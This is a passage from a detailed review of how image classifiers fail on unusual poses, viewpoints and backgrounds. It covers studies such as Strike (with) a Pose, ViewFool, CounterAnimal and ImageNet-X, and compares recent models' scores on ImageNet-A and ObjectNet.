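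They then rendered three million random poses of each object. In this 2018 test, Inception-v3 correctly labelled 3.09% of the poses for the median object. The share ranged from 0.29% for the jeep to 49.88% for the umbrella and averaged about 7% over the 30 objects.

ImageNet's narrow classes account for some of these errors. It has separate labels for minivans, minibuses, moving vans and police vans, and Inception-v3 scored below 1% on all four. A person looking at the underside of a minivan might not know which of these it was either. But many errors were much stranger. Across all the objects and poses, the classifier produced 990 of ImageNet's 1,000 labels.

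### Whether rotation causes the failures

The random poses behind the 3.09% figure varied the object's position and distance as well as its rotation, so the figure isn't the share of rotations that a classifier can handle. The object's centre always stayed inside the frame, but the rest could extend beyond the edge. The distance seems to have varied about fifteenfold, judging by the settings of the differentiable renderer, which Alcorn and colleagues tried to match to the main one. In the check on ordinary views, the distance varied only twofold.

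One of their experiments tested the effect of each parameter separately. For each object, they took 100 random poses that Inception-v3 had labelled correctly, then replaced one parameter at a time with 100 random values and left the other five unchanged.

| Parameter | Errors after the change | Smallest change that caused an error |
|---|---|---|
| Left or right | 42% | 2.0 pixels |
| Up or down | 49% | 4.5 pixels |
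| Distance | 81% | 5.4% of the object's area in the image |
| Yaw | 69% | 10.31° |
| Pitch | 83% | 8.02° |
| Roll | 81% | 9.17° |

Changing only the distance caused about as many errors as changing only the pitch or roll, so the 3.09% can't measure rotation alone.

A smaller experiment suggests that rotation still matters a great deal. Alcorn and colleagues ran the same random search on three soccer balls, which look much the same from every side, and the error rates were only 4% to 5%. The balls varied in distance and position as much as the buses did, so those two factors alone don't make every object unrecognisable. But a soccer ball's pattern may be unusually easy to recognise at a small size. The error rates were 47% for a volleyball and 48% for a ping-pong ball, although the wrong answers were often reasonable ones, such as "golf ball".

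The angles of 8 to 10 degrees in the table were measured from random poses that the classifier got right. Since it got most poses wrong, many of these starting poses were probably already close to ones it got wrong, so the angles don't show that a classifier typically fails on an upright bus tilted by 8 degrees. However, the experiment could also have missed smaller changes that cause an error, because 100 random angles leave gaps of 3.6 degrees on average.

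#### Rotation at a fixed size

In *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses*, Abbas and Deny separated rotation from size. Their ObjectPose images show 17 objects at a fixed size, each turned around one axis at a time in steps of two degrees. They chose objects that a ResNet-50 recognised more than 90% of the time when turned by less than 10 degrees.

The 38 networks they tested in 2022 were on average 29.5 percentage points less accurate on objects turned further than that. This loss is large, but far smaller than the fall from 83% to 3% in *Strike (with) a Pose*. Individual networks lost between 14.5 points, for EfficientNet-L2, which had learned from 300 million additional images, and 45.5 points. The amount of training data seemed to matter more than the type of network.

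Abbas and Deny then combined changes. Turning objects around all three axes at once cost each network another 6 to 16.5 points. When they also shrank the objects, the total loss reached 24.5 to 78.2 points. For most networks, a simple product predicted the result well:

P(correct when turned and shrunk) = P(correct when turned) × P(correct when shrunk).

If this rule also holds for position, several moderate weaknesses can produce a figure as low as 3%. For example, a classifier that was right 30% of the time when only rotation varied, 30% when only size varied and 40% when only position varied would be right 3.6% of the time when all three varied.

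Accuracy fell less for real objects. Abbas and Deny tested the networks on frames from videos people filmed while walking around objects such as benches and toasters. Accuracy was 5.2 points lower on average than on ordinary photographs of the same classes, and four networks with very large training sets did nearly as well on the frames as on the photographs. Walking around an upright bench mostly changes its yaw, as in the ordinary views on which Inception-v3 scored 83%. The networks seem to have much more trouble with objects that lie on their side or point at the camera.

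### Whether other models fail on the same poses

Alcorn and colleagues also tested whether the failures transfer to other networks. For each object, they took 1,350 random poses that Inception-v3 had mislabelled with at least 90% confidence and ran AlexNet and ResNet-50 on them. The median error rates were 99.9% for AlexNet and 99.4% for ResNet-50.

These figures mean little without the same models' failure rates on random poses. For AlexNet, the paper reports a rate of 99.67% in its retraining experiment. AlexNet recognises about three in 1,000 random poses, compared with about one in 1,000 of those that Inception-v3 got wrong. Almost all of the "transfer" to AlexNet therefore occurs because AlexNet fails on nearly every pose.

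The paper doesn't report ResNet-50's error rate on random poses. If it is close to Inception-v3's, at about 97%, ResNet-50 would recognise 30 in 1,000 random poses but only 6 in 1,000 of the selected ones. That would be real transfer, but most of the 99.4% error rate would occur on random poses too.

The wrong labels are better evidence of shared weaknesses. When ResNet-50 was wrong, it gave the same wrong label as Inception-v3 in 27.7% of cases. For AlexNet, the figure was 10.1%. With 1,000 possible labels, this much agreement would rarely happen by chance, unless classifiers often give the same few labels to odd poses of any object.

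The third test used YOLOv3, an object detector with 80 classes. Alcorn and colleagues tested it on 13 objects that it recognised well in ordinary views. It missed or mislabelled the objects in 75.5% of the poses on which Inception-v3 had failed.

By comparison, YOLOv3 failed on only 19% of the random poses that Inception-v3 had labelled correctly. The two models clearly fail on many of the same images. But the objects' size in the image may be part of the reason, since the poses that Inception-v3 got right tended to be closer to the camera. Results also varied by object, and on the poses that Inception-v3 got wrong, YOLOv3 recognised the school bus 0.3% of the time and the umbrella 67% of the time.

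### ViewFool and ImageNet-V

Poses that cause errors in rendered images may not cause them with real objects, because a photographer can't hold a camera at exactly the computed angle and a 3D model never matches the object perfectly. *ViewFool* (Dong, Ruan and colleagues, 2022) addressed both problems by searching for a range of failing viewpoints instead of a single one.

Their method begins with a *neural radiance field*, a small network that learns the colour and density of every point in a scene from about 100 photographs with known camera positions. From this reconstruction, software can compute what a camera would see from a new position. The search then looks for a probability distribution *p* over viewpoints *v* that maximises

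E[*L*(*f*(*R*(*v*)), *y*)] + λ*H*(*p*).

The first term is the classifier's average loss on images from these viewpoints, which is high when the classifier gives little probability to the correct label *y*. The second is the entropy of the distribution, which is larger when the viewpoints are more spread out. Without the entropy term, the search would settle on a single worst viewpoint. λ sets the weight of this term.

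Calculating the gradient through a whole rendered image would take more than 300 gigabytes of graphics memory. Dong and colleagues instead sampled 50 viewpoints from a distribution, rendered the object from each, and shifted the distribution towards the viewpoints where the classifier's loss was highest. They repeated this 100 times.

The camera stayed within limits meant to keep the object recognisable to people. It started four units away and could move at most one unit along any axis, so the object's apparent size varied much less than in *Strike (with) a Pose*. The main test used 100 synthetic 3D models. The table shows how often two classifiers were wrong.

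| Viewpoints | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 (a vision transformer) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 19.3% | 20.7% |
| Random, within the limits | 54.0% | 47.5% |
| Drawn from the distribution found by the search | 88.8% | 82.1% |
| Centre of that distribution, seen in the reconstruction | 98% | 92% |
| Centre of that distribution, seen in the original 3D model | 91% | 88% |

The second row best shows how much classifiers depend on viewpoint. They failed on about half of the random viewpoints, compared with a fifth of the ordinary ones. In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Inception-v3 failed on about 97% of random poses. The two studies used different objects and classifiers, but the limits on the camera probably explain much of the difference. A failure rate over "all poses" depends heavily on which poses the researchers allow.

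The other rows describe the worst case. Nearly every object has at least one viewpoint from which it is misclassified, and using the original model instead of the reconstruction removes only a few of these failures.

Dong and colleagues also photographed eight real objects on white paper, ran the search against ResNet-50 and filmed each object from close to the viewpoint the search found. ResNet-50 misclassified 81% to 100% of the video frames for seven of the objects, including a keyboard, a shoe and a toy-sized school bus. It never misclassified the eighth, an orange, which looks much the same from every side, like a soccer ball. The test had no frames from random viewpoints, so it doesn't show how much the search increased errors on real objects.

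#### The test set

ImageNet-V contains 100 images of each of the 100 synthetic objects, all against a white background. The viewpoints come from the distributions that the search found for ResNet-50. Of 40 classifiers tested in 2022, most scored 70% to 80% on ordinary views of these objects. The two best on ImageNet-V, both vision transformers, scored 49.85% and 47.40%.

Small differences between classifiers' scores on this set mean little. It has 10,000 images but only 100 objects, and a classifier that recognises an object from one viewpoint will usually recognise it from neighbouring ones too. In the extreme case, where a classifier gets either all the images of an object right or all of them wrong, a score near 50% would have a margin of error of about ten points either way.

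Like ImageNet-A, ImageNet-V also has the problem that its images were hard for one model by design. Dong and colleagues took the high error rates of other classifiers as evidence that the viewpoints transfer. On viewpoints found for ResNet-50, those error rates ranged from 59.6% for Swin-B to 90.4% for Mixer-B. But the random-viewpoint baseline is again missing for these classifiers. If Swin-B fails on random viewpoints about as often as ViT-B/16 does, the search raised its error rate by only about 12 percentage points.

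### Training against viewpoint failures

The obvious remedy is to train classifiers on the poses they get wrong. Alcorn and colleagues did this with AlexNet, adding 1,300 failing images of each of their 30 objects to ImageNet's training set. They then tested the network on random poses of the same objects and of seven other objects from the same classes.

| Objects | Errors before | Errors after |
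|---|---|---|
| The 30 in the training images | 99.67% | 6.7% |
| Seven new ones | 99.81% | 89.2% |

AlexNet had learned to recognise one particular school bus from all sides, but not school buses in general. This isn't surprising, since it was trained on only one example of each class. The failing images also formed 30 extra classes, and the researchers point out that the grey background may have been enough to tell these apart from the ordinary ImageNet classes. A network that used the background and then guessed at random among the 30 would be wrong 96.7% of the time, so AlexNet's 89.2% error rate is only slightly better.

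Later work used more objects. *Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (2023) introduced a method called VIAT and a collection of 1,000 3D objects from 100 classes. VIAT alternates between searching for viewpoints that the current classifier gets wrong and training the classifier on them. The search allows several clusters of viewpoints per object, because a chair may be hard to recognise both from above and from below. The paper reports large improvements for convolutional networks and vision transformers.

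The same search produced ImageNet-V+, a test set of nearly 100,000 images. *Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (Ruan, Dong and colleagues, 2023) added a way to certify a classifier, which means calculating how far the viewpoint can move while the label is guaranteed to stay the same.

*Omniview-Tuning* (2024) applied viewpoint training to CLIP-type models. It adjusted only about 3% to 4% of the parameters of three versions of OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP.

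| Model | ImageNet, before | ImageNet, after | ImageNet-V+, before | ImageNet-V+, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 66.5% | 67.8% | 37.1% | 59.5% |
| ViT-B/16 | 67.6% | 69.7% | 44.2% | 61.7% |
| ViT-L/14 | 75.2% | 77.3% | 53.2% | 69.8% |

The gap between the two test sets shrank from between 22 and 29 points to about 8. This did not lower accuracy on ordinary photographs, unlike the training on random backgrounds in *Noise or Signal*.

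However, ImageNet-V+ is a fixed set of viewpoints that were hard for an earlier classifier. A retrained model may fail at other viewpoints that the set doesn't contain. A stricter test would repeat the search against the retrained model, with objects it wasn't trained on.

### How people compare

Some poses make an object hard for anyone to recognize. For example, a jeep seen from directly below could be almost any car. A classifier's errors are therefore easier to interpret when compared with people's. Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues, in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, rendered 51 kinds of object without a background, both upright and rotated. The task was to choose between two labels, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

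The 24 participants first saw each image for 40 or 150 milliseconds, followed by a flickering pattern, much as in Mayo and colleagues' study. They later saw the same images with no time limit, and took about two seconds on average. The table compares the participants with five networks that take only images as input and with SigLIP, a successor of CLIP.

| Viewer | Upright | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
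| People, no time limit | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Five image-only networks (average) | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| SigLIP | 98.0% | 84.0% |

People had no trouble with the rotated objects when given enough time, but they did about as badly as the networks when they saw the images for only 40 milliseconds. The networks were nearly perfect on upright objects and scored 91% to 100% on objects turned by only ten degrees, so the artificial look of the images can't explain their errors.

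The comparison is somewhat unfair to the networks. Ollikka and colleagues used EfficientNet-L2 to choose the images, and 45 of the 96 rotated ones show poses that it got wrong. They left this model out of the comparison, but the other networks share many of its errors. The five networks scored 80.0% on the rotated images that EfficientNet-L2 got right and 54.2% on those it got wrong. According to the paper, EfficientNet-L2 fails on about 14.5% of random poses. Weighting the two scores by that rate gives a rough estimate of 76% for random poses (0.855 × 80.0 + 0.145 × 54.2). The gap between people and the networks would then be about 23 points instead of 32.

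Even this estimate may understate the networks' performance, because the wrong label in each pair was usually the one that EfficientNet-L2 rated most likely. But on the images that EfficientNet-L2 got right, people scored nearly 100% and the best of the five networks scored 82%. People therefore do better than the networks, though by less than in the headline figures.

People and networks also fail on different images. Two viewers who are each right 70% of the time will agree on 58% of the images by chance, because both will be right on 49% (0.7 × 0.7) and both wrong on 9% (0.3 × 0.3). After correcting for this, Ollikka and colleagues found that networks agreed with each other more than with people who saw the images for 40 milliseconds. All the networks labelled a rotated stretcher a "matchstick", perhaps because of its thin legs, while most people recognised its overall shape. People had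 more trouble with a jellyfish, which they could mistake for a lampshade at a glance.

These results seem to conflict with those of Mayo and colleagues, who found that people need no more time for ObjectNet's photographs than for ImageNet's. The images may explain the difference, because Ollikka and colleagues deliberately chose objects that look different from different sides, and it is easier to show a violin pointing straight at the camera with software than for a volunteer to photograph one that way at home.

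### Tests from 2025 and 2026

More recent studies mostly examine a model's image features or its performance on related tasks, rather than whether it names a rotated object correctly. In *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* (2025), models had to mark which parts of an image belong to which object. As the viewpoint angle increased, the outlines became less accurate for every model, including CLIP, its successor SigLIP2, and DINOv3, which learns from images without labels. The largest drops came between 15 and 30 degrees. CLIP's accuracy declined fairly smoothly, without the sharp break that one other model showed.

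*Large Vision Models Can Solve Mental Rotation Problems* (2025) gave models pairs of images and asked whether the second showed the same object rotated or a mirror image of it. CLIP and DINOv3 did better than vision transformers trained on labelled images, but the task became harder for them as the rotations became more complex. This ability is also different from naming objects, since a model could recognise a bus from every side without being able to tell it from its mirror image.

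Models that answer questions about images can usually tell that an object has turned but not how far, according to *Rotated, but How Far?* (2026).

Newer models are therefore still sensitive to viewpoint, but these studies don't show how often this leads to a wrong label. The closest evidence is from 2024, when SigLIP lost 14 points on rotated objects and OpenCLIP, before its extra training, scored 22 to 29 points lower on ImageNet-V+ than on ImageNet. Both tests used viewpoints on which an earlier model had failed, so the loss on random viewpoints is probably smaller.

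A new test would also have to separate two kinds of difficult view. *Not all Views are Created Equal* (2024), which examined the features of nine models, distinguishes *accidental* viewpoints, such as a painting seen from an angle that hides its structure, from viewpoints that are merely uncommon, such as an odd view of a cushion. The cushion is still recognisable, but a classifier can't be expected to name a painting from its edge.

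## Unstaged photographs sorted by background and pose

Researchers can also label ordinary photographs by background or pose and compare a classifier's accuracy between the groups. MetaShift, a collection that Li cites, groups photographs by their annotated contexts. Edited and rendered images let researchers change one factor at a time, but ordinary photographs have no pasted edges or generated flaws, so they need no matched control for editing.

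The drawback is *confounding*, where the groups may also differ in other ways that affect accuracy. Suppose a classifier recognises 90% of polar bears photographed close up and 60% of distant ones, whatever the background. If 80% of the bears on snow are close up but only 30% of those on grass, the classifier scores 84% on snow (0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 60) and 69% on grass. The gap is 15 points even though the classifier doesn't rely on the background. Comparing only bears photographed from similar distances would remove this gap, but researchers can only make such comparisons for factors that someone has recorded.

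### Camera traps

Camera traps remove one source of confounding, because no photographer chooses the angle or waits for good light. Beery and colleagues chose photographs that removed others. All their locations were in the same region and had the same species, and the overall mix of species was similar at familiar and new locations. They trained on photographs from even-numbered days and, for the familiar locations, tested on photographs from odd-numbered days, so both sets covered the same seasons.

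Even so, the classifier made more than twice as many errors at new locations as at familiar ones. Cropping the photographs to the animal only halved the gap, from 22 percentage points to 11. Lighting may explain part of the remaining gap, because some cameras used infrared light and others a white flash. Pose may also contribute, since the paper includes an example in which the classifier labelled a bobcat in an unfamiliar pose "raccoon".

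Each location also had its own mix of species. If one camera mostly photographs opossums, the bush in front of it helps a classifier tested there predict the label "opossum". The gap therefore reflects both the loss of helpful backgrounds and any harm from unfamiliar ones.

Training on more photographs from the same cameras helped only a little. When Beery and colleagues trained on a quarter, half and all of the photographs from each location, accuracy on cropped animals at new locations was 80.6%, 83.0% and 83.4%. New locations reduced performance less for locating animals than for naming them. The average precision of two detectors fell from about 77 at familiar locations to about 71 at new ones.

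Later wildlife studies often compared whole regions, which makes the cause of a failure harder to identify. *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review* (Beery, Morris and Yang, 2019) reports that accuracy sometimes "falls off catastrophically" in a new region, and attributes this to both new backgrounds and species missing from the training data. *The iWildCam 2019 Challenge Dataset* (2019) deliberately combines a new region with a different set of species. An ordinary classifier can't name a species it wasn't trained on, so its errors on those species are not evidence that it relies on the background.

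*WildIng* (2026) introduces a model designed to handle a change of region, and tests it on photographs from the African savanna and on Beery and colleagues' photographs from the American Southwest. The African collection has 46 classes and the American one has 16, so a fall in accuracy between them could again have several causes.

### How CounterAnimal chose its backgrounds

CounterAnimal sorts photographs of the same kind of animal by background. In *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) built it to test CLIP models. These models classify an image by comparing it with a sentence for each class, such as "A photo of ostrich". Most earlier test sets targeted the weaknesses of models trained on ImageNet, and Wang and colleagues suspected that these sets made CLIP look more robust than it is.

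They built the set in four steps:

1. They downloaded the latest 300 to 800 photographs of each animal from iNaturalist, using class names from ImageNet.
2. They removed photographs that had a wrong label, were damaged, showed several kinds of object, or showed the animal mostly hidden or too small.
3. They gave each photograph one of 14 background labels, such as water, snow, sky, road or human, and left out photographs that were hard to label.
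4. They ran one CLIP model on the photographs and kept the animals for which its accuracy varied by more than five points between backgrounds. The background with the highest accuracy became the animal's "easy" group and the one with the lowest became its "hard" group.

The CLIP model used in the last step was a ViT-B/32 trained on LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million captioned images from the web. The final set has 45 kinds of animal, with 7,174 easy photographs and 5,926 hard ones. For example, the CLIP model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow (easy) and 70.9% of those on grass (hard).

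Wang and colleagues defined the two groups by the guide model's accuracy, not by how often an animal appears on each background. Later work often calls the groups "common" and "uncommon" backgrounds. *SwordBench* (2026), which trains on the easy photographs and tests on the hard ones, describes the easy ones as showing animals in their typical habitat. Wang and colleagues also counted how often each animal appears on each background, using a search tool for web training images. The easy background was more frequent for 36 of the 44 animals in these counts, so "common" is usually accurate. Arctic foxes are an exception, with 23 pictures on snow, their easy background, and 26 on grass.

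### How far accuracy fell

All but one of the models that Wang and colleagues tested this way did worse on the hard group. The exception recognised almost nothing in either group. The figures in the table are from 2024 and are averaged across the kinds of animal, so each kind counts equally.

| Model | Easy | Hard | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CLIP models** | | | |
| ViT-B/32, trained on LAION-400M (the guide) | 67.1% | 37.0% | 30.2 points |
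| ViT-B/32, trained on OpenAI's data | 69.1% | 45.6% | 23.5 points |
| ViT-B/16, trained on OpenAI's data | 73.1% | 56.6% | 16.5 points |
| ViT-L/14, trained on LAION-400M | 80.9% | 63.3% | 17.6 points |
| ViT-L/14, trained on DataComp-1B | 89.3% | 79.9% | 9.4 points |
| **Models trained on ImageNet** | | | |
| ResNet-50 | 81.4% | 66.1% | 15.4 points |
| ViT-B/32 | 79.8% | 64.4% | 15.5 points |
| ViT-B/16 | 85.0% | 75.0% | 10.0 points |
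| ConvNeXt-L | 89.1% | 81.5% | 7.7 points |

Larger CLIP models and those trained on carefully filtered data, such as DataComp-1B, tended to lose less accuracy. More web data alone made little difference. A ViT-B/16 trained on LAION-400M lost 20.9 points, and one trained on the much larger LAION-2B lost 20.0.

Models trained on ImageNet lost less accuracy than models of the same design trained with CLIP's method. But the ImageNet models were also more accurate on the easy photographs, partly because they had learned these exact classes from ImageNet. The difference is smaller between models with about the same accuracy on the easy photographs. ResNet-50 lost 2.2 points less than the ViT-L/14 trained on LAION-400M, and ConvNeXt-L lost 1.7 points less than the one trained on DataComp-1B.

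The guide model's own drop in accuracy is somewhat inflated, because picking its best and worst background for each animal favours groups that scored high or low partly by chance, as ranking ObjectNet's rooms did. The five-point rule is a weak safeguard against this, since chance alone produces an average gap of 4.7 points between two backgrounds with about 145 photographs each and an accuracy near 50%. In the final set, though, the guide model lost at least 10 points on every animal, so chance can explain only a small part of its 30-point drop.

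The choice still doesn't fit other models perfectly. Photographs of beavers are labelled "hard" if the background is grass and "easy" if it is water, but a ViT-B/16 trained on the same data as the guide recognised 85.0% of the beavers on grass and 75.7% of those in water.

Wang and colleagues also tried averaging 80 different sentences per class instead of using one, which reduced the guide's fall from 30.2 to 23.5 points. The falls of the three other ViT-B/32 models with the same image size also shrank, by 3.4 to 5.5 points, even though none of them took part in the selection. Most of the guide's improvement therefore probably came from better sentences, although Wang and colleagues took it as a sign that the selection had mainly overfitted the sentence, not the model.

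#### Why CLIP's training does not prevent this

Captions name the object, but Wang and colleagues argue that this doesn't protect a model from spurious cues if the background nearly always matches the caption. Their proof uses a simplified setting with two classes, one feature for the object and one for the background. If the background feature is strong enough, a model trained by CLIP's method misclassifies at least about half of the images whose background points to the other class.

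One test used nine kinds of object on coloured backgrounds, with the background colour matching the object's class in 80% of the training images. Further training with CLIP's method was not meaningfully better than ordinary training on labels at preventing reliance on background colour, even when the captions also named that colour.

### Whether choosing by CLIP's failures favours ImageNet models

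Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they biased the set towards CLIP. They consider this necessary because the set is meant to expose spurious cues that CLIP models have learned from web data, and these cues differ from those in ImageNet. On their project page, which bears the earlier title *Do CLIPs Always Generalize Better than ImageNet Models?*, they claim more broadly that ImageNet-trained models "are more robust than CLIPs".

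A second set in their paper, CounterAnimal-I, is a good test of the broader claim. It was selected in the same way, but using an ImageNet-trained model, apparently ResNet-50, whose accuracy falls the most on this set. For example, the hard background for ostriches is water in CounterAnimal and rock in CounterAnimal-I. The table compares the falls in accuracy on the two sets, with averages calculated from the paper's results.

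| Models | CounterAnimal | CounterAnimal-I |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 trained on LAION-400M (guide for CounterAnimal) | 30.2 points | 19.7 points |
| 27 other CLIP models | 16.6 points | 15.6 points |
| ResNet-50 (apparent guide for CounterAnimal-I) | 15.4 points | 27.7 points |
| 14 other ImageNet-trained models | 13.9 points | 21.5 points |

ImageNet-trained models look more robust when a CLIP model guides the selection, and less robust when an ImageNet-trained model does, even if the two guide models are left out of the comparison. The choice of guide therefore explains much of the apparent advantage of ImageNet-trained models on CounterAnimal, and the broader claim on the project page doesn't hold up.

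*From What to How* (2025) also ranked models differently from CounterAnimal. CLIP models were better than linear classifiers at telling real members of a class from images with only a misleading cue. Earlier researchers had found 50 of the cues in one particular dataset, so this result too may depend on where the cues came from.

The two CounterAnimal sets can't show exactly how much of the reversal comes from the backgrounds. In each set, the same photographs are used to choose the hard groups and to test the models, so models with similar training may simply share errors on those photographs. New photographs of the same animals on the same backgrounds, like those Li took for the hardest pairing, would help to separate the effect of the backgrounds from these shared errors.

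### How much of the fall comes from the background

An animal's background often determines its pose. A flamingo in water is usually standing, while one against the sky is usually flying. The same goes for vultures, which are easy to classify against the sky and hard to classify in a tree. Dung beetles are easy on the ground and hard on a person's hand, where fingers may cover part of the beetle.

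*Concept Regions Matter* (Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi, 2025) argues, in reply to CounterAnimal, that such differences explain most of the fall in accuracy. It studies a CLIP ViT-B/16 that misclassified 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones. Its method divides an image into groups of similar patches, hides each group in turn, and measures how much the match with the predicted label weakens. If the most influential patches lie mainly outside the animal's outline, the method attributes the error to the background.

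They attributed 6.23% of the errors in the easy group and 7.26% of those in the hard group to the background. If these are shares of errors, as the paper's other results imply, background errors affected 2.0% of all easy photographs and 3.4% of all hard ones. The 1.4-point difference is about a tenth of the 14.5-point gap between the groups. Most errors across both groups (60.4%) were confusions between similar classes, such as a jaguar labelled "cheetah".

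However, the background can cause an error even when the animal contributes most to the wrong label. Suppose a jaguar's coat adds 10 points to the score for "jaguar" and 9 to the score for "cheetah", and the grass behind it adds 2 to "cheetah". The model predicts "cheetah" by 11 points to 10, and 9 of those 11 points come from the coat. The method would attribute the error to the animal, although the model would have predicted "jaguar" without the grass.

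There is evidence that the method misses such cases. Agarwal and colleagues also built COVAR, a set of edited images that varies background, viewpoint and scale separately. Changing only the background lowered the same model's accuracy by 23.8 points on average, but the method attributed only 15.6% of the errors on these images to the background, or about 7 errors per 100 images. Flaws in the editing may account for part of the drop, but the method probably undercounts the effect of the background.

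Removing the background from the photographs tests its effect more directly. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) did this with OCCAM, a method that isolates the object before classifying it. The gap between the easy and hard groups stayed at around 10 points for one large CLIP model and 6 for another, with or without OCCAM. Much of the gap for these models therefore seems to come from the animals themselves, such as their pose or size. Both models were among the least affected by CounterAnimal, so the result may not hold for smaller models with larger gaps.

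### Pose and background among ordinary errors

CounterAnimal covers 45 kinds of animal and only those backgrounds on which a model did especially well or badly. *ImageNet-X* (Youbi Idrissi, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2022) instead labelled all 50,000 of ImageNet's validation images and 12,000 training images. An annotator compared each image with three typical images of its class, the ones ResNet-50 classified correctly with the highest confidence. The annotator then ticked which of 16 factors differed, such as pose, background or colour, and described the differences in words.

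Annotators ticked pose for most images, even when it differed only slightly. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues therefore also chose one main factor per image, using a language model to pick the ticked factor closest to the written description. The table shows how common each factor was in the validation images.

| What differs from the typical images | Ticked | Main factor |
|---|---|---|
| Pose, or position in the frame | 79.7% | 30.1% |
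| Background | 70.9% | 29.5% |
| Pattern | 30.8% | 11.9% |
| Colour | 26.0% | 12.3% |
| Subcategory, such as another breed | 7.2% | 1.2% |
| Smaller object | 5.7% | 2.9% |
| Texture | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Another object in front | 0.4% | 0.2% |

To find out which factors go with errors, the researchers calculated an *error ratio* for each:

error ratio = error rate on images with the factor ÷ error rate on all images.

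A ratio of 2 means a model is wrong twice as often on these images as on average. Across 2,200 models, the highest ratios were for texture, subcategory and objects blocked by other objects. For a vision transformer with 84% accuracy, these three ratios ranged from 2.02 to 2.11. Models did relatively well on images that differed mainly in pose or background.

A factor with a high ratio can still be rare among errors. Texture, subcategory and blocking objects are together the main factor in only 1.9% of images, so a ratio of about 2.1 makes them the main factor in about 4% of the transformer's errors. The ratios must average 1 over all images, so the ratios of the common factors can't be far below 1 on average. Pose and background are the main factor in about 60% of images, so they are probably the main factor in around half of the errors or more. But they are about as common among the images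 that models get right, so their frequency alone is no evidence that they cause the errors.

These results also don't contradict the failures on rotated objects in other test sets. An annotator would tick "pose" for a dog facing left as well as for a chair lying on its side, and ImageNet probably has many more photographs like the first. Similarly, a different background may help as much as the typical one, as when a dog is on a lawn instead of in a park. ImageNet-X shows that the ordinary variation in pose and background within ImageNet does relatively little harm, but it has too few unusual cases to show what happens when the variation is extreme.

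Youbi Idrissi and colleagues found that ImageNet's own labels are less accurate for images showing the factors with the highest error ratios, so some of the apparent failures may be correct answers. The factor annotations may also contain mistakes, because most images had only one annotator.

Youbi Idrissi and colleagues also trained ResNet-50 repeatedly, varying only the strength of one change to the training images at a time. Heavier cropping reduced the share of errors associated with pose but increased the share associated with subcategory. Stronger colour changes helped the networks handle differences in colour and brightness but made them more sensitive to pose.

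## What the scores of newer models show

The best models of 2025 correctly label about 93% of ImageNet-A and 88% of ObjectNet. ResNet-152, a classifier from 2015, scored 6% and 29%. Models may have improved because they rely less on background, pose and viewpoint, but larger networks, broader training data, an easier test procedure and test photographs in the training data can also raise scores.

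### Scores since the first classifiers

The table groups the models by how they learned to assign labels. The first group learned ImageNet's 1,000 labels directly. *Zero-shot* models learned from images paired with text, not from ImageNet's labels, and choose the class whose description best fits the image. In a *linear probe*, researchers leave a trained network unchanged and use ImageNet to train only a final layer that turns the network's features into labels.

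The first group's scores come from Hendrycks and colleagues and from Barbu and colleagues. CLIP's scores come from *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021). The other zero-shot scores come from *Perception Encoder* (2025), and the linear-probe scores come from *DINOv3* (2025).

| Year | Model | ImageNet-A | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|
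| | **Trained on ImageNet's labels** | | |
| 2015 | ResNet-152 | 6.1% | 29% |
| 2021 | DeiT-base | 28.2% | |
| | **Zero-shot** | | |
| 2021 | CLIP ViT-L/14, larger images | 77.1% | 72.3% |
| 2021 | BASIC | 85.6% | 82.3% |
| 2022 | CoCa | 90.2% | 82.7% |
| 2023 | LiT-22B | 90.1% | 87.6% |
| 2024 | EVA-CLIP-18B, larger images | 88.9% | 83.6% |
| 2025 | SigLIP 2 g-opt | 90.5% | 88.0% |
| 2025 | PEcore G | 92.6% | 88.2% |
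| | **Linear probe** | | |
| 2023 | ViT-22B | 83.8% | 74.3% |
| 2023 | DINOv2 | 81.7% | 66.4% |
| 2025 | SigLIP 2 g | 84.6% | 78.6% |
| 2025 | DINOv3 | 86.9% | 79.0% |
| 2025 | PEcore G | 89.0% | 80.2% |

PEcore G was trained on 5.4 billion captioned images and 22 million videos. It scores 92.6% on ImageNet-A, slightly above the 90% that Hendrycks and colleagues estimated for people. On ObjectNet it scores 88.2%, below the roughly 95% that people scored in Barbu and colleagues' preliminary test. It gets about 555 of ImageNet-A's 7,500 photographs wrong, and the 127 photographs that Li and colleagues' volunteers dropped as faulty could account for almost a quarter of these errors.

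These models were still ahead in September 2026. *IronViT* (2026) compares recent networks on ImageNet and four related test sets, including ImageNet-A, and finds that the PEcore and SigLIP 2 models have the best zero-shot averages.

### Why the rows are hard to compare

Three networks appear both as zero-shot models and with linear probes, if the two SigLIP 2 entries are the same network. One of the three is ViT-22B, which LiT-22B uses to process images. The table shows how the three networks' scores change from zero-shot to linear probe.

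| Network | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-22B | 85.9% → 89.5% | 90.1% → 83.8% | 87.6% → 74.3% |
| SigLIP 2 g | 85.0% → 89.1% | 90.5% → 84.6% | 88.0% → 78.6% |
| PEcore G | 85.4% → 89.3% | 92.6% → 89.0% | 88.2% → 80.2% |

All three gain about four points on ImageNet but lose 8 to 13 on ObjectNet. One possible reason is that the final layer learns cues specific to ImageNet's photographs, such as their usual backgrounds. But the tests also differ in other ways.

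One difference is the list of classes. The zero-shot test on ObjectNet covers the 113 classes shared with ImageNet, and the model apparently chooses only among these. If the probe has to choose among all 1,000 ImageNet labels, as ResNet-152 did in the original test, there are many more wrong labels it could pick.

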